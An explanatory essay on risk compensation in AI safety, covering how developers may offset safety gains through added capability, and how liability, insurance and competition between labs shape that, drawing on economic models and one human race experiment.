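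Safety work that people underrate is therefore better than work they overrate. Trammell considers doing safety work in secret but notes that this would rarely succeed, since a developer can't use a method it hasn't heard of. A commenter suggested instead publicising how little overrated measures achieve. Another thought that people who build AI and people who work on its safety differ mostly in their beliefs about the risk, not in what they want. Trammell believed that both differences mattered, but replied that offsetting works as before if the two groups' estimates of the risk differ only by a constant factor.

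Nobody can currently say how wrong developers are about the productivity of their safety research, because no one has measured it in units of *hazard*, the monthly chance of a catastrophe (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). Gan works through a scenario based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, in which the last and most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as a limit of about 1 per cent a month allows. A developer that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to bring the model within the limit. If the research were only half as productive as the developer believed, it would need about 34 months, and a developer that released the model after 17 would run about seven and a half times the risk it thought it was running.

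### Lags

Developers also need time to respond. A company that hears about a better monitoring method has to test it, decide what it is now willing to build, and then build it. In the example with *k* = 1, the chance of survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78 when the safety work doubles, stays there until the company releases its stronger system, and then falls to 0.47. A researcher would measure an offset share of 0 during the wait and 1.8 after the release.

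Trammell concludes from this that safety work is more valuable in areas where developers are slow to respond, because the world is safer in the meantime, and that safety researchers shouldn't be reassured if no company has sped up in response to a paper they published last month. Road studies may also miss delayed responses, because drivers learn that their cars are safer partly by noticing that fewer of their friends get hurt, which can take years.

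The order of decisions makes a similar difference. A developer can offset a safety gain only if it can still change its plans. If it has already committed to a system when outsiders find a way to make that system safer, the whole gain remains, at least until the next system.

The lag at an AI company could be short. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November 2026, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The worked model predicts this sequence for a developer that fear had held back. But a company would also do this if it had simply finished its safety work and released a product no more dangerous than the last one. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how much harm OpenAI expected from each system.

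### The assumptions that carry the result

The most important assumption is that the developer is below its ceiling, but several others matter too, including the formula for survival. Trammell shows that functions other than the exponential can also produce a full offset. For example, if *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* = 0, the developer chooses a survival chance of two thirds however much safety work there is.

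He also says that his results hold for *P* = *S*/(*C* + *S*), but this needs a correction. With that formula, a developer always wants more capability once *S* exceeds *k*, so it has no best choice unless capability is capped. With a cap of 3 and *k* = 1, its chosen capability jumps from 0 to 3 as soon as *S* passes 1, and the chance of survival drops from 1 to 0.25. Capability then stays at 3, so further safety work has its full effect, and survival rises to 0.40 at *S* = 2 and 0.57 at *S* = 4. Safety work still backfires, but only at the jump, so a researcher who began observing afterward would see no offsetting.

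The model also has only one kind of accident, a catastrophe that happens immediately or not at all and in which the developer loses everything it values. This fits extinction much better than it fits fraud or a leak of customer data, where a company loses some money and carries on. Most safeguards that companies install today deal with these smaller harms.

The developer also does no safety work itself, so it can't cut back when outsiders do more. Trammell left this out deliberately to study risk compensation without crowding out. A real company can both take more risk and cut its own safety work, which would make the offset share larger than in his examples.

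Finally, the developer chooses its capability freely, without a rival or a regulator. In Gan's model, a regulator controls the pace, but this does not always protect a safety gain. Under a limit on the monthly hazard, a lab slows down just enough to stay at the limit. If its safety research turns out to be more productive, then as long as the limit binds, the lab speeds up until the hazard is back at the limit. Under a rule that fixes how the lab divides its computing power, the same gain lowers the hazard and leaves the dates unchanged.

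## When the harm falls on people outside the company

A climber who buys a stronger rope and tries a harder route mostly risks her own life, but AI often harms people who had no part in the decision to take the risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

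In Trammell's model, a catastrophe destroys everything the developer values. A real company bears only a fraction of the damage from most harms, and the size of that fraction affects both how much risk the company takes and how much of a safety gain it offsets by taking more risk.

### The developer's share of harm

The *developer's share of harm*, *t*, is the fraction of the total harm that the developer pays for, such as through damages, fines or lost contracts. It ranges from 0, when other people bear all the harm, to 1, when the developer pays for all of it.

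The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. As in Trammell's model, *C* is capability, including how widely people use the system, and *S* is safety work. The developer's benefit is 10*C* − *C*²/2, which is highest at a capability ceiling of 10. Total expected harm is 10*C*/*S*, and the developer pays the fraction *t* of it. One more unit of capability adds 10 − *C* to its benefit and 10*t*/*S* to its bill. It stops where the two are equal, at *C* = 10 − 10*t*/*S*. The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from 2 to 4:

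| Developer's share *t* | Capability, *S* = 2 | Total harm, *S* = 2 | Capability, *S* = 4 | Total harm, *S* = 4 | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 47.5 | 9.75 | 24.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 8.75 | 21.9 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 18.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 | 1.5 |

A developer that pays in full starts at a capability of 5. If it stayed there, harm would fall from 25 to 12.5. Instead it moves up to 7.5, so harm falls only to 18.75 and half the safety gain is lost. A developer that pays a tenth starts at 9.5, close to its ceiling of 10, and moves up only to 9.75, which offsets less than 3 per cent of the gain. In general, when safety work rises from *S*₁ to *S*₂, the offset share is *tS*₁ / (*S*₂(*S*₁ − *t*)), which grows with *t*.

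The last row describes a developer that loses more than the harm it causes, perhaps because a court adds punitive damages. The safety gain backfires for this developer, but it still causes less harm than any other in the table, both before and after the gain. A low offset share can therefore be a bad sign, because the company may never have been careful.

Making the developer pay in full and doubling safety work are partly substitutes. Starting from *t* = 0.1 and *S* = 2, raising *t* to 1 cuts harm by 22.5, doubling safety work cuts it by 23.1, and doing both cuts it by only 28.75. Outside researchers therefore have the least reason to worry about offsetting at companies that pay for little of the harm they cause.

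A developer that pays for less of the harm it causes has less reason to do its own safety work. If it pays for all the harm, doubling *S* raises its benefit, net of what it pays for harm, from 12.5 to 28.1, so it would spend up to 15.6 on the improvement. If it pays for a tenth, its net benefit rises only from 45.1 to 47.5, so it would spend at most 2.4 to remove 23.1 units of harm. Much worthwhile safety work would then happen only if somebody else paid for it.

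### Pedestrians, polluters and banks

A seat belt lowers only the driver's own risk, whereas the safety work in the table reduces all harm in the same proportion. So the rise in pedestrian deaths after some seat belt laws doesn't necessarily contradict the reasoning above, even though drivers face consequences for few of those deaths.

Some AI safeguards are more like the seat belt. Suppose a company pays in full for leaks of its customers' data, which cause harm of 10*C*/*S*, and pays nothing for fraud against strangers, which causes harm of *C*. A better filter against leaks doubles *S* from 2 to 4, and the company raises capability *C* from 5 to 7.5. Harm from leaks falls from 25 to 18.75, but harm from fraud rises from 5 to 7.5, even though nobody has weakened the controls on fraud. When a company pays for only a small share of the total harm, offsetting stays small only for safeguards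 that reduce the harm it doesn't pay for.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examines a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge some parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent, apparently because investment in pollution control fell, not because production rose. This supports the prediction that a firm does less safety work of its own when it bears a smaller share of the harm. The study doesn't test offsetting, because the decision didn't make any factory safer.

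Banks are a harder case for the theory. Depositors and taxpayers may bear much of the loss when a large bank fails, which suggests that banks would offset little of a safety gain, but capital rules can let them offset all of it. Under the international rules of the 2000s, a bank needed capital worth 8 per cent of its loans, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan counted in full, while a top-rated security made from such loans could count at a fifth of its value. With $8 million of capital, a bank could hold $100 million of the loans or $500 million of the securities. If the securities carried a fifth of the risk per dollar, a bank that switched from the maximum in loans to the maximum in securities kept the same total risk, an offset share of 1. If they were riskier than their rating, its total risk rose. Kroll and colleagues count the 2008 financial crisis among the disasters in which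 new financial technology gave people a reason and a way to underrate risk.

In this example, the rule held the bank back, not the prospect of paying for its losses. An AI developer may likewise offset much of a safety gain even if it pays for little of the harm it causes, if a regulator or a promise it has made was keeping it well below its ceiling.

### Harm that comes back through the courts

AI developers already face public legal and financial consequences for some harms. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to tell investors about its legal risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists among these a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover and an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Anthropic had also given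 some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit.

Copyright owners are better placed to sue than most victims because they can identify the works a company used, and many owners can sue together. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam would have to find out which AI system the criminal used and prove that its developer was careless, and the criminal is the more obvious person to blame. Developers therefore probably never face claims for many smaller harms. People who say a chatbot drove a relative to suicide can more easily identify the company, and some have sued.

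Software has mostly escaped the liability rules that apply to the rest of the American economy, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which expects AI to help end this. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, has largely shielded websites from claims over what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks it may protect AI companies less because their systems help write the content, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

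Existing law still leaves gaps. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should widen the duty of care so that people can recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He also proposes borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a victim rely on how a product failed without identifying the exact defect. Both changes would increase the developer's share of the losses.

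In most such cases a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This fault rule gives it a strong reason to do safety work, but it can also cause offsetting. Suppose a developer pays for all harm at *S* = 2, which a court would call careless, and for none at *S* = 4, which a court would call careful. Doubling its safety work raises its net benefit from 12.5 to 50, so it would spend up to 37.5 on that work, more than twice as much as under a rule that always made it pay. But its share of the harm is then 0, so it goes to its ceiling of 10. Harm is 25 both before and after, so the offset share is 1.

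How closely real law resembles this depends on whether courts ask only how carefully a company built its system, or also how widely it should have released it. Fathom, an AI governance organization, objects that jurors without expertise would have to decide what was reasonable years earlier, and that by then the verdict would teach companies little about current practice. This is a good argument against relying on lawsuits to set standards. But the uncertainty also helps, because a company that can't tell whether it has met the standard can't count on its share falling to zero.

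A law that protected any developer complying with it would remove this uncertainty. One proposal would shield developers from claims over users' misuse if they accepted oversight by government-authorized private bodies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed such protection in an essay of 30 November 2026, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants liability to stay based on fault, but writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies". He also thinks that liability alone can't ensure safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would remain liable under his plan even when they met the new requirements. On the illustration's logic, he is right to resist a shield, because it would lower the developer's share just as its systems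 became safer.

Some members of Congress want to raise the share directly. A bipartisan group of senators pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later, a House Democrat presented a draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages, as Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

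### Insurance

Insurance can raise or lower the developer's share. Vrolix reports the claim that car insurance makes roads more dangerous, because drivers who don't fear the bill take less care. Economists call this *moral hazard*. If a developer with *t* = 1 bought a policy that paid nine tenths of all claims for a fixed price, it would behave like the developer with *t* = 0.1, and total harm at *S* = 2 would rise from 25 to 47.5. If the price instead rose with expected claims, the developer would still pay for every unit of risk it added, and the policy wouldn't change its choice.

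Insurers try to price AI risk in this way. Hindustan Times describes insurers that test a system in simulation before writing a policy, which amounts to an outside audit. It also describes brokers who expect insurers to require safeguards as a condition of cover. Such testing could matter even if the policy paid only a small part of a large loss, because investors would take an insurer's refusal as a warning.

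The insurance policies on offer for AI harm are small compared with the largest possible claims. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while insurers who specialize in AI put the largest companies' possible liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. These insurers have cover to sell, so their estimate may be high. Still, $50 million would cover only a thousandth of a $50 billion claim. The head of one of these insurers, Testudo, says that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Smaller losses are easier to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far.

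Insurers have since begun to withdraw some of that cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 US states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the standard versions remove cover for injuries, property damage or harms such as defamation when generative AI causes them. The exclusions apply to general policies that ordinary businesses buy, so many of the excluded losses would fall on a developer's customers. Those customers may use AI less, or demand indemnities that would pass the losses back to the developer.

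Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants a larger insurance market because he thinks insurance speeds up AI adoption. More adoption may well be good for the economy, but it also increases exposure to risk. An uninsured developer has to pay its own losses, as far as it can, and a cheap policy would remove that reason for caution.

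### Losses larger than the company

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If one of its systems caused $1 trillion of damage, all of that money would cover about 8 per cent. The shareholders could also lose the rest of the company's value, which would restrain them even if the victims never received it. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth, so any damage beyond that amount costs them nothing more.

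Insurers can't fill this gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could, with some strain, cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. It calls larger ones, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, all but uninsurable. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate."

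So the share is probably highest for medium-sized harms with identifiable victims, such as copyright infringement. It is low for small frauds that nobody traces back and for disasters that would bankrupt the company. By the illustration's logic, offsetting would cancel little of the benefit of safety work on these disasters, provided that only the prospect of lawsuits held the developer back.

### When the developer is a victim too

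This proviso may fail for the worst disasters, because the people who run AI companies would suffer from them too. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had foreseen biological weapons that could threaten millions, and AI misbehaviour that could in extreme cases threaten humanity. An Anthropic researcher who resigned that September accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance that AI causes human extinction above 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

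Human extinction would kill the developer's own employees too. A company with 5,000 employees would suffer less than a millionth of the deaths, but a person's restraint depends on how her own loss compares with her own gain, and someone who dies loses everything. For extinction, then, the developer resembles Peltzman's driver or Trammell's developer, and offsetting could be large.

How strongly self-interest restrains an employee depends on how likely she thinks the disaster is. US transport officials value reductions in the risk of death at roughly $13 million per life saved. An employee who valued her own life at that rate would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying for $13,000, which she could easily gain from a small rise in the value of her shares. For a 1 in 10 chance, the same rate gives $1.3 million, but most people would want far more, since the rate applies only to small risks. A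 selfish employee who thinks the danger is remote will hardly hold back, while one who shares the view of the researcher's colleague has good reason to.

The reply is much weaker for disasters short of extinction. An attack that killed ten million people at random worldwide would kill only about 1 in 800 of the developer's staff. Owners may be more exposed than staff to a purely economic disaster. A pension fund with shares in an AI company may also hold shares in the banks and power companies that an attack would hit. But pension funds don't usually decide when a company releases a model.

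Many people also care about strangers. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and bring the model's behaviour closer to human intentions. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic faced no imminent claim for damages, so the expected cost of lawsuits is a poor explanation. Concern for other people may explain the delay, but so may commercial motives. Amodei says in his essay that many recruits joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices, and that rivals took more interest in a practice once candidates cited it. A reputation for safety also helps a company that has just sold shares and wants to influence legislation.

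Whatever the motive, a company that gives up six weeks behaves as though its share were higher than its legal bills suggest. It should therefore cause less harm than a company that cares only about lawsuits, but offset more of any safety gain because it has more caution to give up. A measure of *t* based on damages and fines would be too low for such a company. The revenue a company sacrifices to avoid harming others is a better guide, though it can change with the company's leadership or its rivals' behaviour. Even people who fear for their own lives have less reason to wait if they expect a rival to run the same risk anyway.

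## What competition between developers does to safety gains

In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance trade-off model, which describes how pressure from rivals affects safety gains. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Safety researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values and explain it to every company and government, but a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

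Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, explains how competition could erase the benefit of a safety discovery. The discovery lets a firm either make its system safer at the same performance or build a stronger system at a risk it already accepted. The firm has good reason to build the stronger system if its rivals might do the same. When they all do, none of them gains on the others, and the added safety can disappear completely.

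A small example shows the mechanism. Two firms each choose a capability *C*, and a firm's chance of winning the market is its share of their combined capability. If both choose 1, each wins half the time, and if one of them moves to 2, it wins two thirds of the time. The winner releases its system, and the world survives with probability exp(−*C*/*S*), as in Trammell's model of a single developer, where *S* is safety work. A firm gets 1 if it wins and no catastrophe follows, and otherwise nothing. When the firms are level, a little more capability raises a firm's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2*C*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. Each firm therefore stops at *C* = *S*/2. Suppose also that neither can build anything beyond a capability of 3. The table compares these firms with firms that ignore the danger:

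| Safety work *S* | Capability, careful firms | Chance of catastrophe | Capability, careless firms | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 2 | 39% | 3 | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 39% | 3 | 39% |
| 12 | 3 | 22% | 3 | 22% |

Careful firms offset the whole safety gain until they reach the limit of what they can build, and after that they offset nothing. Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged for the careful pair and lowers it by 25 percentage points for the careless pair. Capability in this example is useful only for beating the other firm, so a firm without a rival would choose a capability of 0. Rivalry therefore causes all of the risk that the careful firms take.

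Modeling Cooperation reaches the same conclusion with the full model. Firms that don't care about safety already operate at their *performance boundary*, which corresponds to the capability ceiling, so safety discoveries always reduce their risk. For firms that are somewhat careful, only the largest discoveries are certain to help. Total risk can rise, but only if the discovery helps at every level of performance and the firms' chances of winning follow one particular formula. The group thinks this is very unlikely in practice. It also notes that a safety discovery might lead researchers to new technologies that move the boundary. Firms at the boundary would then offset some of the gain, though probably less than firms far from it.

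### When only one firm becomes safer

A firm may keep a safety method to itself, or its rival may be unable to use it. Suppose that in the example only firm A doubles its safety work, from 2 to 4. It raises its capability from 1 to 1.66. Firm B, whose safety work hasn't changed, raises its capability from 1 to 1.17 to keep up. If B wins, the chance of catastrophe is now 44 per cent, up from 39. The overall chance falls from 39 to 38 per cent, but it would have fallen to 31 if neither firm had raised its capability. The offset share is 0.87, and part of the added risk comes from firm B.

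*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government that makes inputs such as computing power cheaper for AI developers. In the model, cheaper inputs can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power. The effect can also depend on which firm gets the subsidy. Subsidizing a firm that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm.

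### The first model of the race

These models build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the original model as a race between any number of firms to build a transformative AI system, in which each firm decides once how much of its speed to give up for safety. In the model, cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning and encourages its competitors to cut theirs, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

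In a version with two firms, disaster is most likely when the firms are close in skill. A firm's speed is its skill minus its safety, which runs from 0 to 1. The faster firm wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Suppose the better firm leads by 0.2 in skill and the loser gets nothing. The other firm can drop its safety to 0, so the leader can set its own no higher than 0.2 without risking defeat, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.6, it could set its safety at 0.6, and the chance would be 40 per cent.

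Now suppose researchers halve the speed a developer must give up for each unit of safety. The leader still gives up 0.2 in speed but now reaches a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The offset share is 0, because the laggard had already given up all its safety and can't go faster. Rivalry therefore causes offsetting only if the firm that sets the pace still has some safety to give up.

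### When rivals can watch each other

In both models, firms choose once and can't respond to what their rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any moment, to anything between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Fudenberg and Koh wrote it in September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and wanted to know when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement.

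A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is below the firms' top speed and outside their control. There is no danger while the more capable of the two systems is at or below the threshold. Once that system is above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this danger at once, because the system remains dangerous until the threshold catches up. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability grows, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows.

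Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. Under *pacing*, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold rise together at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader waits for it unless safety is too far behind. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by departing from it while the other firm follows it.

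The conditions are easiest to see when the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two racing firms see their profits grow at a rate of α − β, and two pacing firms at *g*(α − β), so pacing costs each of them (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth. If the danger is smaller than this, pacing isn't worth it even when both firms do it. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress goes on eating into its profits. If the danger is smaller than this larger amount, racing is an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, firms may end up in either pattern. With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are:

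| Speed of safety progress *g* | Pacing is an equilibrium if the danger is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if the danger is at most | Result if the danger is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Either |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Pacing only |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so the danger matters only relative to the cutoffs. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by waiting for safety.

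In this table, fast enough safety progress rules out racing. But if the danger starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous as well as less profitable, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* comes to the firms' top speed, if each unit of distance adds no more than 4 to the danger. Faster safety progress can rule out racing only if the danger grows more steeply than that. So when danger builds up gradually, two firms that expect each other to race may keep racing however good safety research becomes.

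If two pacing firms learn that safety research will now advance twice as fast, they double their own speed and turn all of the added safety into capability. Danger was zero before and stays at zero, so the speedup doesn't offset any reduction in harm, though it might look like a full offset. Racing firms can't respond to a safety gain by speeding up, because they are already at top speed. If the gain moves them from racing to pacing, harm falls by more than an engineer would have expected, so the offset share is negative.

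This is much more hopeful than the example with two careful firms, mainly because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a system below the threshold is perfectly safe. In the example, every increase in capability adds some risk. If no level of capability is perfectly safe, firms that keep pace with safety research still run a risk.

How far firms start above the threshold also matters. Evenly matched firms that are far above it keep racing, because by waiting they would lose too much growth and still be exposed to the danger in the meantime. One large discovery could raise the threshold close enough to their level for them to pause, but a small one would not.

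Pacing also depends on how soon firms can see each other's progress. If each firm's newest system stays hidden until it goes on the market after a fixed lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. When the danger lies between the two cutoffs, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is short. In the middle row of the table, with a discount rate of 3, the lag must be below about 0.09 units of time, which is roughly how long two racing firms would take to increase their profits by 9 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's unreleased models, such as the testing organization METR, could shorten the lag. They also note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted losses to society as well as their own lost profits.

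### How much speed the contest adds

Gan (2026) tried to quantify the race between AI developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the *takeoff period*, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, with the safety share fixed at 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

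Racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they spend 0.06 per cent on capability research and finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent.

These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they chose to do so. The result therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make labs race this fast, but not whether real labs face one that strong. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or the danger at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no contest is strong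 enough to make labs spend half their computing power on capability research.

In the model, labs race because they want the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan does it first and 39 per cent if he does it second, an average of 65. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to what it gains from speed, including the prize. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44 per cent. The claim that the contest explains over 90 per cent of the gap therefore holds for only one order of removal and one level of danger.

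Gan's labs also take back part of a safety gain. The table shows what happens when safety research becomes more productive:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if research stays at 50% | Capability research share that labs choose | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95%, the maximum | 44% |

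Gan puts the offset share between 0.26 and 0.34. Doubling the productivity of safety research still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 31 percentage points. The common rule also lets labs speed up a little when safety research improves by a quarter. They raise their research share from 0.06 to 0.22 per cent, and the risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent.

Gan then makes every lab spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5. Racing labs respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1 per cent. Offsetting explains only a small part of this difference. Interpolating between the rows of the table suggests that the chance would have been about 46 per cent if the labs had kept capability research at 50 per cent. Most of the remaining danger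 comes from labs that were already racing and still are.

The model probably overstates this offset, because it leaves out the revenue a lab loses when it moves computing power from customers to research. Gan also applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls. The accord doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so he expects them to keep racing, which would offset part of any safety gain.

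A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone would. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the level the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. Labs do slow to the common pace if everyone publishes every capability finding immediately, because then nobody can get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

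Adding rivals also increases the risk in two models of competition between developers. In Gan's model, where each new lab brings its own computing power, two labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50 per cent and four spend 95 per cent, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead splits a fixed pool of industry resources among the firms and, according to Gan's summary, finds that adding firms moves resources toward speed. More rivals don't necessarily increase the offset share, however, because four labs already at their maximum in Gan's model can't speed up when safety improves slightly.

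### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with another to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who went further won a prize worth £2. But every Unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent for someone who always chose Unsafe.

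Lowering the maximum risk works like a safety gain because it makes the same choices less dangerous. In the simplified game that Fernández Domingos and Han solved mathematically, both players choose Safe throughout when the maximum is 90 per cent and Unsafe throughout when it is 60 per cent, so the safety gain would backfire. But real players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both maximums, and 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent.

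The average chance of a setback for a winner was therefore roughly 0.9 × 56 = 51 per cent in the most dangerous version and 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 per cent in the least dangerous. The second figure would have been 5.6 per cent if people had chosen Unsafe no more often in the least dangerous version than in the most dangerous. The offset share is about 0.02, far below that of the NASCAR drivers who crashed more often as their cars became safer. The estimate is rough because winners chose Unsafe more often than losers. The 10 per cent version was also added later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two.

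Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In their main analysis, the odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors they included. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

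The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the result was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's first choice in the game. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but little to the idea that players who are behind drive the race.

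The experiment also can't show that competition makes people take more risk, since every player had a rival. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can harm people outside the race. Even so, players' behaviour changed little when the danger fell ninefold, which is a reason not to treat a model's equilibrium as a direct estimate of how much added risk-taking will offset a safety gain.

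### Shared assumptions and predictions

All the formal models treat a developer as a single decision-maker that pursues its own payoff and knows how dangerous its system is. A company that underestimates the danger could race where these models predict pacing. Like Trammell's model, these models largely ignore crowding out and assume that a disaster ends everything for the firms, so they fit a loss of control over AI better than they fit fraud.

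Within these limits, the models all predict that rivalry makes firms move faster than they would jointly choose to, and that firms already at top speed can't offset a safety gain by going faster. Gan's calculation and Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria both imply that restraint works much better when all firms adopt it than when only one does.

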